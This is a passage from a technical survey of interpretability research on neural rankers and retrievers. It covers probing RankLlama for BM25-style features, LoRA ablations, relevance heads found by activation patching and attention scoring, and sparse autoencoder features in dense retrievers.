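The data were 500 MS MARCO queries with BM25's top 100 passages for each. For every layer, the researchers stored the residual stream after the feed-forward block and averaged it over all tokens, which gave one vector of 4,096 numbers per layer. For each feature and layer they then trained a linear probe on more than 5,000 query-passage pairs, with a penalty that sets most of the probe's weights to zero. They measured the fit by

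R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the probe's prediction and ȳ the average. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A negative score means that the probe did worse than that guess, although Chowdhury and colleagues describe it as a negative correlation.

A feature counted as found if its R² exceeded 0.85 in any layer, and as absent if its R² was below 0.1 in the last layer. The absent features also included passage length, the sum, maximum and variance of TF, and the sum and maximum of TF × IDF.

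The probe fits the mean of TF/L very well but the sum not at all, and these results are hard to reconcile. The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of query words, so only variation in query length could make one harder to recover than the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which may reflect the probe more than the model.

Averaging over tokens also favours some features. If a neuron fires at every passage token that matches a query word, its average is roughly the number of matches divided by passage length, even if the model never corrects for length. Averaging also discards most information about length, which may be why the probe did not detect it. However, the fits were similar, with minor exceptions, when the researchers used the maximum over tokens instead, so averaging cannot explain all the results. Failing to find a feature in the last layer is weak evidence that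 the model lacks it, because RankLlama computes its score from the last token's final vector alone, and the other tokens' vectors in that layer have no effect on the score.

The probe's failure to recover BM25 has another possible cause. Chowdhury and colleagues computed IDF from the 100 passages retrieved for each query. A word such as "snowfall" probably occurs in most passages retrieved for a query about snowfall, so its IDF there is low, however rare it is in the whole collection. RankLlama reads one passage at a time and has no access to the other 99. The probe did recover the variance of TF × IDF, which uses the same IDF values, so this cannot fully explain the failure either. But it does make the failure weaker evidence against the BM25-like circuit that Lu and colleagues traced in MiniLM.

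The researchers also probed for combinations of features, such as the sum of the covered ratio, the mean of TF/L and the variance of TF × IDF, and found strong fits. The fits for sums add no evidence beyond the individual probes, because if linear probes can predict each of three quantities, another linear probe can predict their sum.

To partly check whether the model uses what the probes found, the researchers estimated how much the best-fitting neurons in the last layer contribute to ranking quality. These neurons ranked in the 95th percentile in 79 of 100 cases for RankLlama2-7b and 84 of 100 for the 13b model. They therefore matter for ranking, but possibly because of other information they carry.

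### How consistent are the four models?

Chowdhury and colleagues ran the same probes on three more rerankers. One, RankLlama2-13b, is a published model built on Llama 2, like the 7b model. They fine-tuned the other two, RankLlama3-8b and RankPythia-6.9b, themselves. All four models rank about equally well, with an NDCG@10 between 0.743 and 0.760 on the TREC Deep Learning 2019 set, compared with 0.506 for BM25.

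To compare the models, the researchers took each feature's highest R² in any layer and plotted the four profiles on one chart. In every model, the number and ratio of covered query words scored between 0.95 and 0.98, and the sum of TF/L scored near zero. They conclude that the results are "broadly consistent" and not specific to one LLM.

The chart supports a narrower claim because agreement between the models varies by feature. The largest differences were in the maximum of TF and the variances of TF and TF × IDF, where RankPythia tended to score higher. The variance of TF × IDF is one of the four features on the "found" list, but the models agree less on it than on word coverage. The study reports no measure of overall agreement and no repeated training runs, which would show how much scores differ by chance. The chart also shows only the highest value in any layer, so it can't distinguish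 two models that encode a feature at the same layer from two that encode it at layers 3 and 30.

Chowdhury and colleagues also probed the models on scientific documents and on duplicate questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum. RankLlama2-7b, RankLlama3-8b and RankPythia each gave similar results on these datasets and on MS MARCO. In RankLlama2-13b, the probes could read passage length and the sum and mean of TF on MS MARCO, but not on the other data. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that the 13b model overfitted to MS MARCO. The two Llama 2 rerankers also differ on MS MARCO itself, since passage length and the sum of TF are listed as absent from the 7b model.

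The four models also share most of the traits that could explain their agreement. All are decoder-only models that read the query before the passage, three are from the Llama family, and all learned to rank from MS MARCO with the same loss and kind of fine-tuning. The study reports no probes from before fine-tuning, so word coverage may have been just as readable then. It also leaves open whether a different training set or loss would change the profile, and whether an encoder such as MonoBERT would match it under the same probes.

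### What fine-tuning adds

Developers trained all these rerankers with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each matrix. A weight matrix W becomes W + BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. With rank r = 1, the correction to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because the original weights are unchanged, researchers can switch off the correction in one part of the network and measure how much worse the model ranks.

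In *How Relevance Emerges*, Nijasure, Chowdhury and Allan (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on MS MARCO using LoRA. With rank-1 updates, the models reached an NDCG@10 of 0.751, 0.728 and 0.745 respectively on the 2019 TREC set. The success of such small updates suggests that the pretrained models already contained most of what ranking requires. Training runs can vary a good deal, though, since Mistral reached only 0.579 with rank 2.

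Nijasure and colleagues then switched off the corrections to either the attention blocks or the feed-forward blocks. Llama's NDCG@10 fell from 0.766 to 0.599 with only the attention corrections left, and to 0.434 with only the feed-forward corrections. Attention seems to matter more, and the order was the same in Mistral and Pythia. But when the researchers trained only the feed-forward corrections from the start, Llama reached 0.750, about 98% of the full result. Where a model learns to rank therefore depends partly on which components training can change. Ablation shows which components a trained model relies on, but another training run could have put the same ability elsewhere.

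For the models with only feed-forward corrections, they also varied which of the 32 layers kept those corrections. They conclude that layers 5 to 15 contribute most, but the three models depend differently on the other layers.

| Layers with corrections (NDCG@10) | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | 0.668 | 0.556 | 0.590 |
| 0–15 | 0.707 | 0.564 | 0.746 |
| 5–31 | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.619 |

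Adding the first five layers raises Pythia's score by 0.157 and Mistral's by 0.008. Adding the last 16 layers raises Mistral's score by 0.127 and Pythia's by 0.030. So a rule such as "relevance is in the middle layers" holds only loosely, even for models with the same number of layers and the same training data.

In *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) tested the attention corrections in RankLlama2-7b by keeping them in only one part of the network or removing them from only that part. The feed-forward corrections stayed on throughout. Layers 10 to 18 mattered most in both tests, and layer 29 stood out outside that range. Keeping the attention corrections in six layers between 10 and 18 raised NDCG by more than 0.4 over the base model, out of a total gain of 0.712.

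That figure overstates what the six layers contribute, because the base model also lacks the feed-forward corrections. In the Llama 3.1 model that Nijasure and colleagues tested, those corrections alone supplied 43% of the gain. To isolate the contribution of attention, Perlman and colleagues would need to use a model with only the feed-forward corrections as the baseline. Their test was also easy, because each of the 50 queries had one relevant passage among 99 random ones.

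Perlman and colleagues then measured how fine-tuning changed where the heads attend. Attention from passage tokens to query tokens rose in layers 8 to 22. Attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell after that. Attention between identical words, a measure that also counts a token attending to itself, mostly fell from layer 11 on. This seems at odds with the Matching Heads in MiniLM, but when they counted only passage words attending to the same word in the query, the increases in attention closely followed the gains in ranking.

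| Change in attention | Correlation with NDCG gain when six layers keep their corrections |
|---|---|
| To identical words anywhere | 0.37 |
| From passage to query | 0.71 |
| To rare words | 0.92 |
| From passage words to the same words in the query | 0.92 |

These correlations come from groups of six layers, and neighbouring groups share five, so there are far fewer independent observations than groups, and any two quantities that peak in the middle of the network will correlate. "Rare" also covers every word except roughly the 180 most frequent, so the measure mainly separates content words from words like "the", whereas IDF is continuous.

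Perlman and colleagues repeated the analysis on a version of RankLlama trained to rank whole documents. Again, the most important region was in the middle, at about layers 7 to 16, and attention from document to query followed it. The other features varied more between the two models. They describe their account as correlational because they did not change the attention patterns to see whether the ranking changed.

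### Relevance or passage quality?

All these studies look for features that relate a query to a passage. A reranker could also learn which passages are good answers to almost any query, for instance because they are complete and well written. *Revealing MonoT5's Learning Mechanisms via Prompt-Token Adaptation* (Braga, Macavaney and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this is mostly what MonoT5 learned. MonoT5 is a reranker built on T5, an encoder-decoder model, and was also trained on MS MARCO.

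Braga and colleagues compared MonoT5 with the original T5 and found that the largest changes were in less than 1% of the parameters. They then trained Light-MonoT5, which updates only a small subset of the parameters, and removed low-quality passages from the collection using QT5, a model that estimates passage quality without a query. On the remaining passages, Light-MonoT5 ranked as well as MonoT5. They infer that most of MonoT5's additional training went into judging passage quality.

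The result fits that explanation but does not establish it. Removing bad passages makes the task easier for both models, which alone could close the gap between them. Light-MonoT5 must also assess relevance to rank well, so MonoT5 presumably does too. A more direct test would compare the two models on pairs of passages of equal quality, only one of which answers the query. The explanation still matters for RankLlama because the 19 MSLR features include no measure of writing quality, so probing for them could not have shown whether the model encodes it.

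### Relevance judgments without fine-tuning

General chat models can judge relevance without any such training. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, applied activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a document answers a query (pointwise), and whether the first of two documents is more relevant than the second (pairwise).

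The experiments used 100 MS MARCO queries, each with a relevant document and an irrelevant one that BM25 had retrieved. The pointwise test patched activations from the run with the relevant document into the run with the irrelevant one. In the pairwise test, the two runs had the same documents in opposite orders. Each patch was scored by how much of the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits it restored, as a share of the total.

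Liu and colleagues describe three stages:

1. In the early layers, the model collects information at the document and query tokens.
2. In the middle layers, this information interacts with the instruction.
3. From about layer 15, the signal appears at the last token, where a few heads turn it into an answer.

As in the TAS-B experiments, the method guarantees where the signal starts and ends, which in the pointwise test is the document and the last token. The test is informative about the path between them, which runs through the instruction tokens and reaches the last token around layer 15. With the pointwise prompt, patching the attention block at the last token around that layer restored 0.35 of the difference.

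At the last token, heads 15.4 and 31.1 had by far the largest effects. The output of head 31.1 corresponds almost directly to "yes" or "no", while the output of head 15.4 corresponds to no clear word. At the query tokens, heads 8.11, 10.1 and 10.2 mattered most. Patching only these tokens' attention to the document had effects similar to patching the heads' whole output (the correlation across heads was 0.65 for pointwise prompts and 0.82 for pairwise ones). But even the strongest of these heads restored only about 10% of the difference.

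To test whether the model needs these heads, the researchers replaced the outputs of 80 of its 1,024 heads with their averages, choosing 20 for each of four positions: the document, the query, the instruction and the last token. F1, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.91 to 0.47 on pointwise judgments, where guessing scores 0.5. When the model reordered BM25's top 20 passages, NDCG@10 fell from 0.62 to 0.51, the level of BM25's own order. Removing 80 random heads, a proper control that the TAS-B ablations lacked, made almost no difference.

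Much of the damage came from removing heads at the last token. Removing 20 heads there lowered F1 to 0.55, while removing the 20 chosen at the query lowered it to 0.81 and the 20 chosen at the document to 0.90. Heads that act at the last token may serve any yes-or-no question, so the effect of removing them is weak evidence about how the model represents relevance. Repeating the ablation on unrelated questions would show how specific these heads are to relevance.

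Findings about layers transfer fairly well between prompts. Liu and colleagues ranked the layers by their effect under each prompt and compared the rankings with rank-biased overlap, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The overlap exceeded 0.5 for attention at every position except the document, but for the feed-forward blocks it was high only at the last token, at nearly 0.8. However, the two prompts were similar by design. In a pilot test where the model answered "document A" or "document B" instead, the later layers behaved differently at the last token.

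The pattern by layer was also similar on Natural Questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 showed the same general progression, with two differences. Attention in the first layer also had a strong effect at the document, and the query position mattered less. Liu and colleagues describe the mechanism as universal, but their evidence across models covers only whole attention and feed-forward blocks. They report no matching heads and no ablations for Qwen or Mistral.

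The order of the query and document makes a comparison with RankLlama even harder. In these prompts the document comes first, so query tokens can attend to it. RankLlama's input starts with the query, so passage tokens can attend to the query but query tokens can't attend to the passage. Two heads with the same function would therefore attend in opposite directions in the two models.

The instruction can also change the judgment even when the texts stay the same. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) patches activations between prompts that assign the model different roles, which separates the instruction's effect from the document's.

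### Ranking by attention alone

If some heads attend to the relevant document, a search system can rank documents by that attention without using the model's answer. *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers* (2024) introduced this method as in-context re-ranking (ICR). The prompt contains all the candidates, followed by the query. A document's score is the attention its tokens receive from the query tokens, summed over every head and layer. ICR then subtracts the score the document gets when the query is "N/A", to correct for attention it receives regardless of the query.

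Later studies kept only the best heads. In *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) selected 16 heads on one task by how much attention they give to documents known to be relevant, then tested them on another task. The table gives NDCG@10 on BEIR, with the candidates in random order, and recall on LongMemEval, which tests whether a model can find facts in long chat histories.

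| Heads chosen on | Llama 3.1 8B: BEIR | Llama 3.1 8B: LongMemEval | Qwen2.5 7B: BEIR | Qwen2.5 7B: LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.475 | 83.9% | 0.319 | 80.2% |
| LongMemEval | 0.471 | 85.6% | 0.321 | 83.2% |
| No selection (all heads) | 0.428 | 73.2% | 0.226 | 67.1% |
| Random heads | 0.375 | 59.8% | 0.199 | 57.2% |

Heads chosen on either task work nearly as well on the other, in both models. This is the clearest evidence of transfer between tasks for any component in this literature. The selection is also fairly stable. Zhang and colleagues chose 64 heads using each of three separate samples of 128 questions, and any two of the lists shared at least 50 heads.

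Attention to a relevant document is not enough if a head attends equally to the irrelevant ones. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore scored each head h by

exp(s⁺/t) / [exp(s⁺/t) + Σ exp(s⁻/t)]

where s⁺ is the head's attention to the relevant document, each s⁻ is its attention to one of 49 irrelevant but similar documents, and t controls how sharply the score separates them. They kept the eight best heads in each model. Averaged over BEIR, these gave Llama 3.1 8B an NDCG@10 of 0.521, compared with 0.513 for eight heads chosen by Zhang and colleagues' rule and 0.502 for all heads. The contrastive heads also had the best average in Mistral 7B, Qwen3 4B and Granite 3.2 8B.

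Tran and colleagues chose the heads on Natural Questions. When they used biomedical, financial or fact-checking data instead, at least six of the eight heads stayed the same and the BEIR average changed by at most 0.003. In Llama, the original heads also improved on the first-stage ranking in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese, whereas the four TAS-B heads did not stand out in Spanish. The heads transferred less well to Quora, where relevance means that two questions are duplicates. The contrastive heads in Llama scored 0.823 there, below the 0.867 of the retriever whose results they reordered.

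The researchers select heads separately for each model, so no individual head transfers between models in these studies. The selection method does transfer, and the selected heads are in roughly the same location. The best contrastive heads are in layers 8 to 14 of Llama and 9 to 18 of Mistral, both of which have 32 layers. Tran and colleagues add that removing the last half of the layers barely affects the ranking. This must be true in Llama, because all eight heads are in the first half and later layers cannot change the attention in earlier ones. Removing the layers saves computation, but it adds no evidence about where the model processes relevance. *Where Relevance Emerges* (2026) studies that question for ICR by examining how much each layer contributes.

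Different selection rules pick different heads, even within one model. In Llama, the contrastive list shares three of its eight heads with the list from Zhang and colleagues' rule, and none with heads chosen for copying words from a long text. Yet the heads on the first two lists rank documents almost equally well. Many heads evidently carry similar information, so a head's absence from a list is weak evidence that it has no role in ranking.

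Good rankings from attention also don't show whether the heads respond to repeated words, related meanings or both. *ReAttn* (2026) limits a bias towards word matches by reducing the attention given to query words that occur in many of the candidates, using an IDF computed from those candidates. This correction helps, which suggests that raw attention overweights matches on words common among the candidates.

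The only link between these lists and the patching results is head 8.11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is one of the eight contrastive heads and one of the three heads that Liu and colleagues singled out at the query tokens. Lists of eight and three heads drawn at random from the model's 1,024 would share 0.02 heads on average, though both methods tend to pick heads in the middle layers, which makes a coincidence somewhat more likely. Because the two studies used different prompts, data and methods, their agreement makes head 8.11 the best-supported relevance head in an LLM so far. However, its effect on the model's own judgment is small, and the strongest contrastive heads, in layers 13 and 14, are not among those that Liu and colleagues highlight.

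## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features in different dense retrievers?

Most studies of rankers start from a list of candidate features. Chen and colleagues tested TAS-B for term frequency because an axiom concerns it, and Chowdhury and colleagues probed for 19 features that engineers had already designed. This approach can test the listed features but can't find one that nobody thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which doesn't need a list, is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, so that a few entries are enough to rebuild each activation. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and try to work out what it represents.

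### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding

Let x be an embedding of d numbers. The dictionary has m directions w₁ to wₘ, where m is usually several times d or more. The encoder gives each entry an activation. In the common TopK version it keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions that remain:

z = TopK[W_enc(x − b) + b_enc]

x̂ = b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

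Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², often with a small extra term to revive entries that have stopped activating. Older sparse autoencoders add a penalty, λ‖z‖₁, on the sum of the activations instead of fixing k.

Suppose the embedding is x = (1.2, 1.5), the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and k is 1. If the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, the activations are the dot products 1.2, 1.5 and 1.92. The SAE keeps only the largest, 1.92, which gives x̂ = 1.92 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.152, 1.536) and an error of 0.0036. Without the third entry, it would use (0, 1) and the error would be 1.44. Training therefore moves entries towards combinations that occur often in the data.

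Because a bi-encoder scores by dot product, the dictionary also splits up the score. Leaving out the offset b, the score of the rebuilt query and document is

q̂ · d̂ = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ(q) × zⱼ(d) × (wᵢ · wⱼ)

There are more feature directions than embedding dimensions, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. As a result, a "snowfall" feature in the query can raise the score of a document with a "blizzard" feature. If all the directions were perpendicular, only features active in both texts would affect the score, much as only shared words affect it in BM25.

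An SAE trained on final embeddings can describe what the retriever outputs but not which attention heads produced it. Training it to minimize squared error also pushes it to capture whatever varies most between texts, whether or not that matters for ranking.

### How much ranking quality survives

In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained separate sparse autoencoders on OpenAI text-embedding-3-small embeddings of 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. The autoencoders had 3,072 to 12,288 features, with 16 to 128 active at a time. As both numbers grew, the reconstruction error fell from about 23% to 9% of the error from always guessing the average embedding. They left open how well the reconstructed embeddings perform on a standard benchmark.

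Two later studies did measure this, using MS MARCO. *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features* (Kang, Wang and Xiong, 2024) studied the retrievers BGE-base and MiniCPM-Embedding. It doesn't state the size of its dictionaries, but its example features have index numbers above 194,000. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) used 32 dictionary entries per embedding dimension, or 24,576 for its main retriever, SimLM, and then trained new SAEs on TAS-B and GTR-T5 with the same settings. In the table, MRR is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage.

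| Retriever | Study | Measure | Original | Rebuilt, k = 32 | Rebuilt, k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | Kang and colleagues | MRR, MS MARCO | 0.361 | 0.298 | 0.346 |
| MiniCPM | Kang and colleagues | MRR, MS MARCO | 0.377 | 0.313 | 0.354 |
| SimLM | Park and colleagues | MRR@10, MS MARCO | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| TAS-B | Park and colleagues | NDCG@10, TREC 2019 | 0.721 | 0.573 | 0.626 |
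| GTR-T5 | Park and colleagues | NDCG@10, TREC 2019 | 0.687 | 0.527 | 0.590 |

The rebuilt embeddings lose 17% to 23% of the original quality with 32 active features and 4% to 14% with 128. The SAE therefore misses some information that the retriever uses for ranking, and that information will be absent from any list of the SAE's features.

Kang and colleagues reduced the loss in retrieval performance by adding a second term to the training objective. For each query, they turned the scores of 16 relevant documents into probabilities and penalised the difference between the original and reconstructed probabilities. With 128 active features, this raised the MRR of a search that used only the sparse activations from 0.276 to 0.331. However, the autoencoder retains performance partly because it was trained to do so, and its dictionary may depend on the training queries.

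Searching with the sparse activations counts only features that the query and document share, and it did worse than searching with the rebuilt embeddings. At k = 32, the MRR for BGE was 0.272 with the sparse activations and 0.298 with the rebuilt embeddings. For MiniCPM it was 0.191 and 0.313. By the formula above, the difference comes from pairs of different features and from the offset. An explanation that lists only the shared features therefore leaves out much of the score, especially in MiniCPM.

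### What the features seem to stand for

All these studies used a language model to label the features. O'Neill and colleagues gave GPT-4o the five abstracts that activated a feature most, along with some that didn't activate it. GPT-4o-mini then predicted from the label alone whether the feature would activate on six other abstracts. For a typical feature, the correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.65 to 0.71 in computer science and 0.85 to 0.98 in astrophysics.

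Park and colleagues ran an intrusion test, in which GPT-4.1 mini had to pick out the one passage in ten that did not activate a feature. It succeeded 86% of the time at k = 32 and 76% at k = 128, compared with 46% for the individual entries of SimLM's embeddings and 10% for guessing. Six graduate students also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher for a query, and were right in 90% to 94% of cases. They saw the passages as well as the labels and activations, so some of that accuracy may come from reading the passages rather than from the labels.

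One of their failure cases shows a mistake that can be described using features but can't be described using an axiom about word counts. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and failed to retrieve the correct passage, which was about viruses. The query and the wrong passage shared a feature labelled as the immune system. The correct passage activated a feature for viruses that need host cells, but the query did not.

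Feature labels can be misleading, though. In the study by Kang and colleagues, one of the top BGE features for a passage about divorce attorneys' hourly fees is labelled "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions", so it seems to respond to the word "court" in any sense. Another feature, labelled "stimuli, patterns, response, signals, activation", is among the top five for three of their four sample queries, including one about eyeglasses and one about coughs. That label seems to describe the labelling procedure rather than any text.

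Nearly all the published examples of features are topics, names, words or phrases. None are term frequency, IDF or document length, though retrievers may still encode these quantities. Labellers see the texts that activate a feature most, which makes topics easier to identify than counts, and a repeated word may only raise the activation of that word's feature instead of activating a separate one for frequency. Appending "snowfall" to a document and recording which activations change would connect the two lines of research.

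Park and colleagues treated each feature as a word and scored documents with a BM25-like formula. At k = 32 this reached an MRR@10 of 0.343, higher than with the rebuilt embeddings. Without the IDF weights and the rest of the formula, the score fell to 0.274. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 32,768 entries on the token vectors of Contriever, Nomic and a ColBERT-type model. On the two single-vector retrievers, BM25 over the features did better than the model's own scoring. Both results show that rare features are informative, just as rare words are, but they don't show that the retrievers compute BM25, because the researchers supplied the formula.

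### Does editing a feature change the ranking as predicted?

O'Neill and colleagues point out that raising feature i by δ and decoding the result is the same as adding δwᵢ to the embedding, where wᵢ is the feature's decoder vector. Editing a query this way therefore changes its dot product with each document embedding d by δ × (wᵢ · d). Any direction, even a random one, would move the ranking in this way, so the open question is whether the new results fit the feature's label.

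The test used 50 queries in each field. For each query, one active feature was switched off and an unrelated one switched on, and a language model then compared the two result lists and picked the changed features from five options. When the edited query kept a cosine similarity of 0.75 to the original, the model was right about 20% more often than when another language model had rewritten the query in words. The test included only features with very accurate labels, so the result applies to those features rather than the whole dictionary.

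Kang and colleagues boosted one feature at a time in queries with two possible readings. For "What is the primary focus of a university education?", boosting a feature for jobs and wages raised the number of job-related documents in the top five from two to three, and boosting one for learning raised the number of learning-related documents from three to five. In nine of their ten published examples, the count changed in the expected direction, and in the tenth it stayed at zero. In another experiment, they boosted the query's strongest feature in the relevant documents and reached a perfect MRR of 1.0. This result is weak evidence because they used the relevance labels to choose which documents to boost, and a large enough boost in almost any direction shared with the query would have the same effect.

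Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder with a 12,288-entry dictionary on E5-large-v2. When they switched off an "industrial safety" feature in a query about safety guidelines for heavy machinery operators, the top result dropped to ninth place and sentences about changes in regulations moved up. A fair test of this kind compares the edited query's ranking with the ranking from the same query reconstructed by the autoencoder without edits, because reconstruction alone reorders results.

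Kang and colleagues call the link between features and retrieval correlational. That seems too cautious a description of the edit, since changing the embedding does cause the ranking to change. But the edit happens after the last layer, so it can't show whether the network computed that feature as a unit, and "correlational" seems about right for the retriever itself.

### Has anyone matched features between retrievers?

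No known study matches SAE features between two retrievers, or between two training runs on the same retriever. Park and colleagues came close when they trained SAEs on SimLM, TAS-B and GTR-T5 with identical settings, but they compared how well each SAE reconstructed its retriever's embeddings, not which features it learned. Clavié and colleagues trained five SAEs with different random seeds for each retriever and averaged the retrieval scores. These averages can be stable even if every SAE learns different features.

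The example tables of Kang and colleagues list the top five features of both retrievers for the same queries, which allows an informal comparison. For "how long is cough in children lasting", BGE has a feature labelled "time, duration, sleep, hours, minutes" and MiniCPM has one labelled "time, duration, intervals, periods, estimation". These could be the same feature. MiniCPM also has two features specific to coughs, while BGE has a general one for health and one for weather forecasts. Labels this broad would make almost any two retrievers look alike, so they are poor evidence for or against shared features.

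O'Neill and colleagues matched features only between dictionaries for one embedding model. At k = 16, more than 1,100 features recurred almost unchanged (cosine above 0.95) in dictionaries of 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 entries, and the number dropped sharply for larger k. Between the astrophysics and computer science dictionaries, most features had no close counterpart. A few matched almost perfectly, but some of these had unrelated labels, such as "Substructure in dark matter and galaxies" and "Subgraphs and their representations". Perhaps both features represent something like "parts of a larger structure", and each labeller saw examples from only one field. Finding such pairs and noticing that their labels differ requires comparing both directions and labels.

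### How well do dictionaries for language models agree?

Work on language models gives some idea of what to expect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on one feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. TopK SAEs were more sensitive to the seed than the older kind with an ℓ₁ penalty, and all the retrieval studies above used TopK or a close variant.

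The percentage depends on what counts as shared. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose in pairing the features of two dictionaries one to one to maximize total similarity. Under its strictest measure, a feature is shared only if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions give the same pair, and both cosines exceed 0.7.

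Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 dictionary entries each on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run's dictionary had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs. Recurrence rates were mostly very high or very low, with many features recurring in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The 75% and the 30% come from different models, dictionary sizes and criteria, so they don't contradict each other.

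The unstable features were active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones) and responded more to surface forms such as word fragments and punctuation. Removing them did little harm to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. This may not hold for retrieval, where rare features help distinguish documents. An unstable feature for an unusual name could decide a ranking even though it hardly affects next-word prediction.

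### Why dictionaries differ when the information is the same

Two sets of directions can span the same space without having any direction in common. For example, dictionary A could have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and dictionary B could have (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The embedding (2, 1, 1) has activations of 2, 1 and 1 in A and 1.67, 1.67 and 0.67 in B, and both dictionaries reconstruct it exactly. But no direction in A has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in B, so the two dictionaries share no features under the usual threshold of 0.7.

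If most texts involved only one of A's directions, sparsity would favour A, because B would need several entries for each text. But when the concepts usually occur together, A and B are equally good, and the random start determines which one is learned. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2, where the unstable features didn't recur individually but together filled much the same region of the space in each run. Functional behaviour therefore does not guarantee that features are reproducible, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states.

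We couldn't interpret a low feature overlap between BGE and SimLM without knowing the overlap between two SAEs both trained on BGE. If those two SAEs shared only 30% of their features, a 25% overlap between BGE and SimLM would be close to the most we could expect.

### One dictionary for two models

Features from different retrievers have to be matched by the texts that activate them, or learned by a single SAE trained on both models' embeddings, because their directions can't be compared by cosine similarity. BGE-base and MiniCPM embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the dimensions match, independent training leaves the order and orientation of the axes arbitrary.

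A crosscoder learns one set of feature activations for two models, A and B, and gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction in model B has a length of zero, the feature belongs to model A alone. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that this practically never happens in a standard crosscoder, because the joint objective favors features that serve both models. It proposes reserving some features for each model from the start.

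*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applied a standard crosscoder to an ordinary language model and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It classed 18,940 features as shared, although for many of them the directions in the two models had a cosine near zero. The paper concludes that the method overestimates what models share. That may be right, but we would also expect a low cosine for a truly shared feature if the two models' axes don't correspond. It would be more convincing to check whether the feature responds to the same texts when each model is encoded separately.

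*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes a similar check. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and the sparse activations computed from one model must reconstruct the activations of all the others. *SharedSAE* (2026) also aims to learn one dictionary shared across language models. Applied to two retrievers, such a method would show how much of one retriever's embedding the other retriever's features can reconstruct, though it would still favour shared features by design.

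Other work compares whole feature spaces without matching individual features. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) does this for language models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) measured how often two models agree on an item's ten nearest neighbours, and agreement was typically higher for SAE features than for the original embeddings. This suggests that an SAE removes some of the differences between models. But two models can agree on neighbours even if their features are quite different.

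### Translating one embedding space into another

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) offers striking evidence that text encoders have something in common. Its method, vec2vec, learns to translate embeddings from one encoder's space into another's without seeing the same text embedded by both. Small adapters map each encoder's vectors into a common space, where different encoders' vectors for the same text are nearly identical.

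| Translation from a third encoder | Cosine with the true embedding | True text ranked first | Average rank of the true text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into GTR, vec2vec | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| Into GTR, optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 2,774 |
| Into GTE, vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |
| Into GTE, optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |

Optimal transport, the baseline here, matches the two clouds of points to minimize the total mismatch between them. In GTE its cosine is almost as high as vec2vec's, yet it never ranks the right text first. A high cosine between embeddings therefore means little on its own. The ranks are better evidence, and they show that the encoders arrange texts similarly enough for points to be matched from the arrangement alone. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations for the same alignment. If a rotation alone were enough, every dot product would stay the same, and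 so would every ranking.

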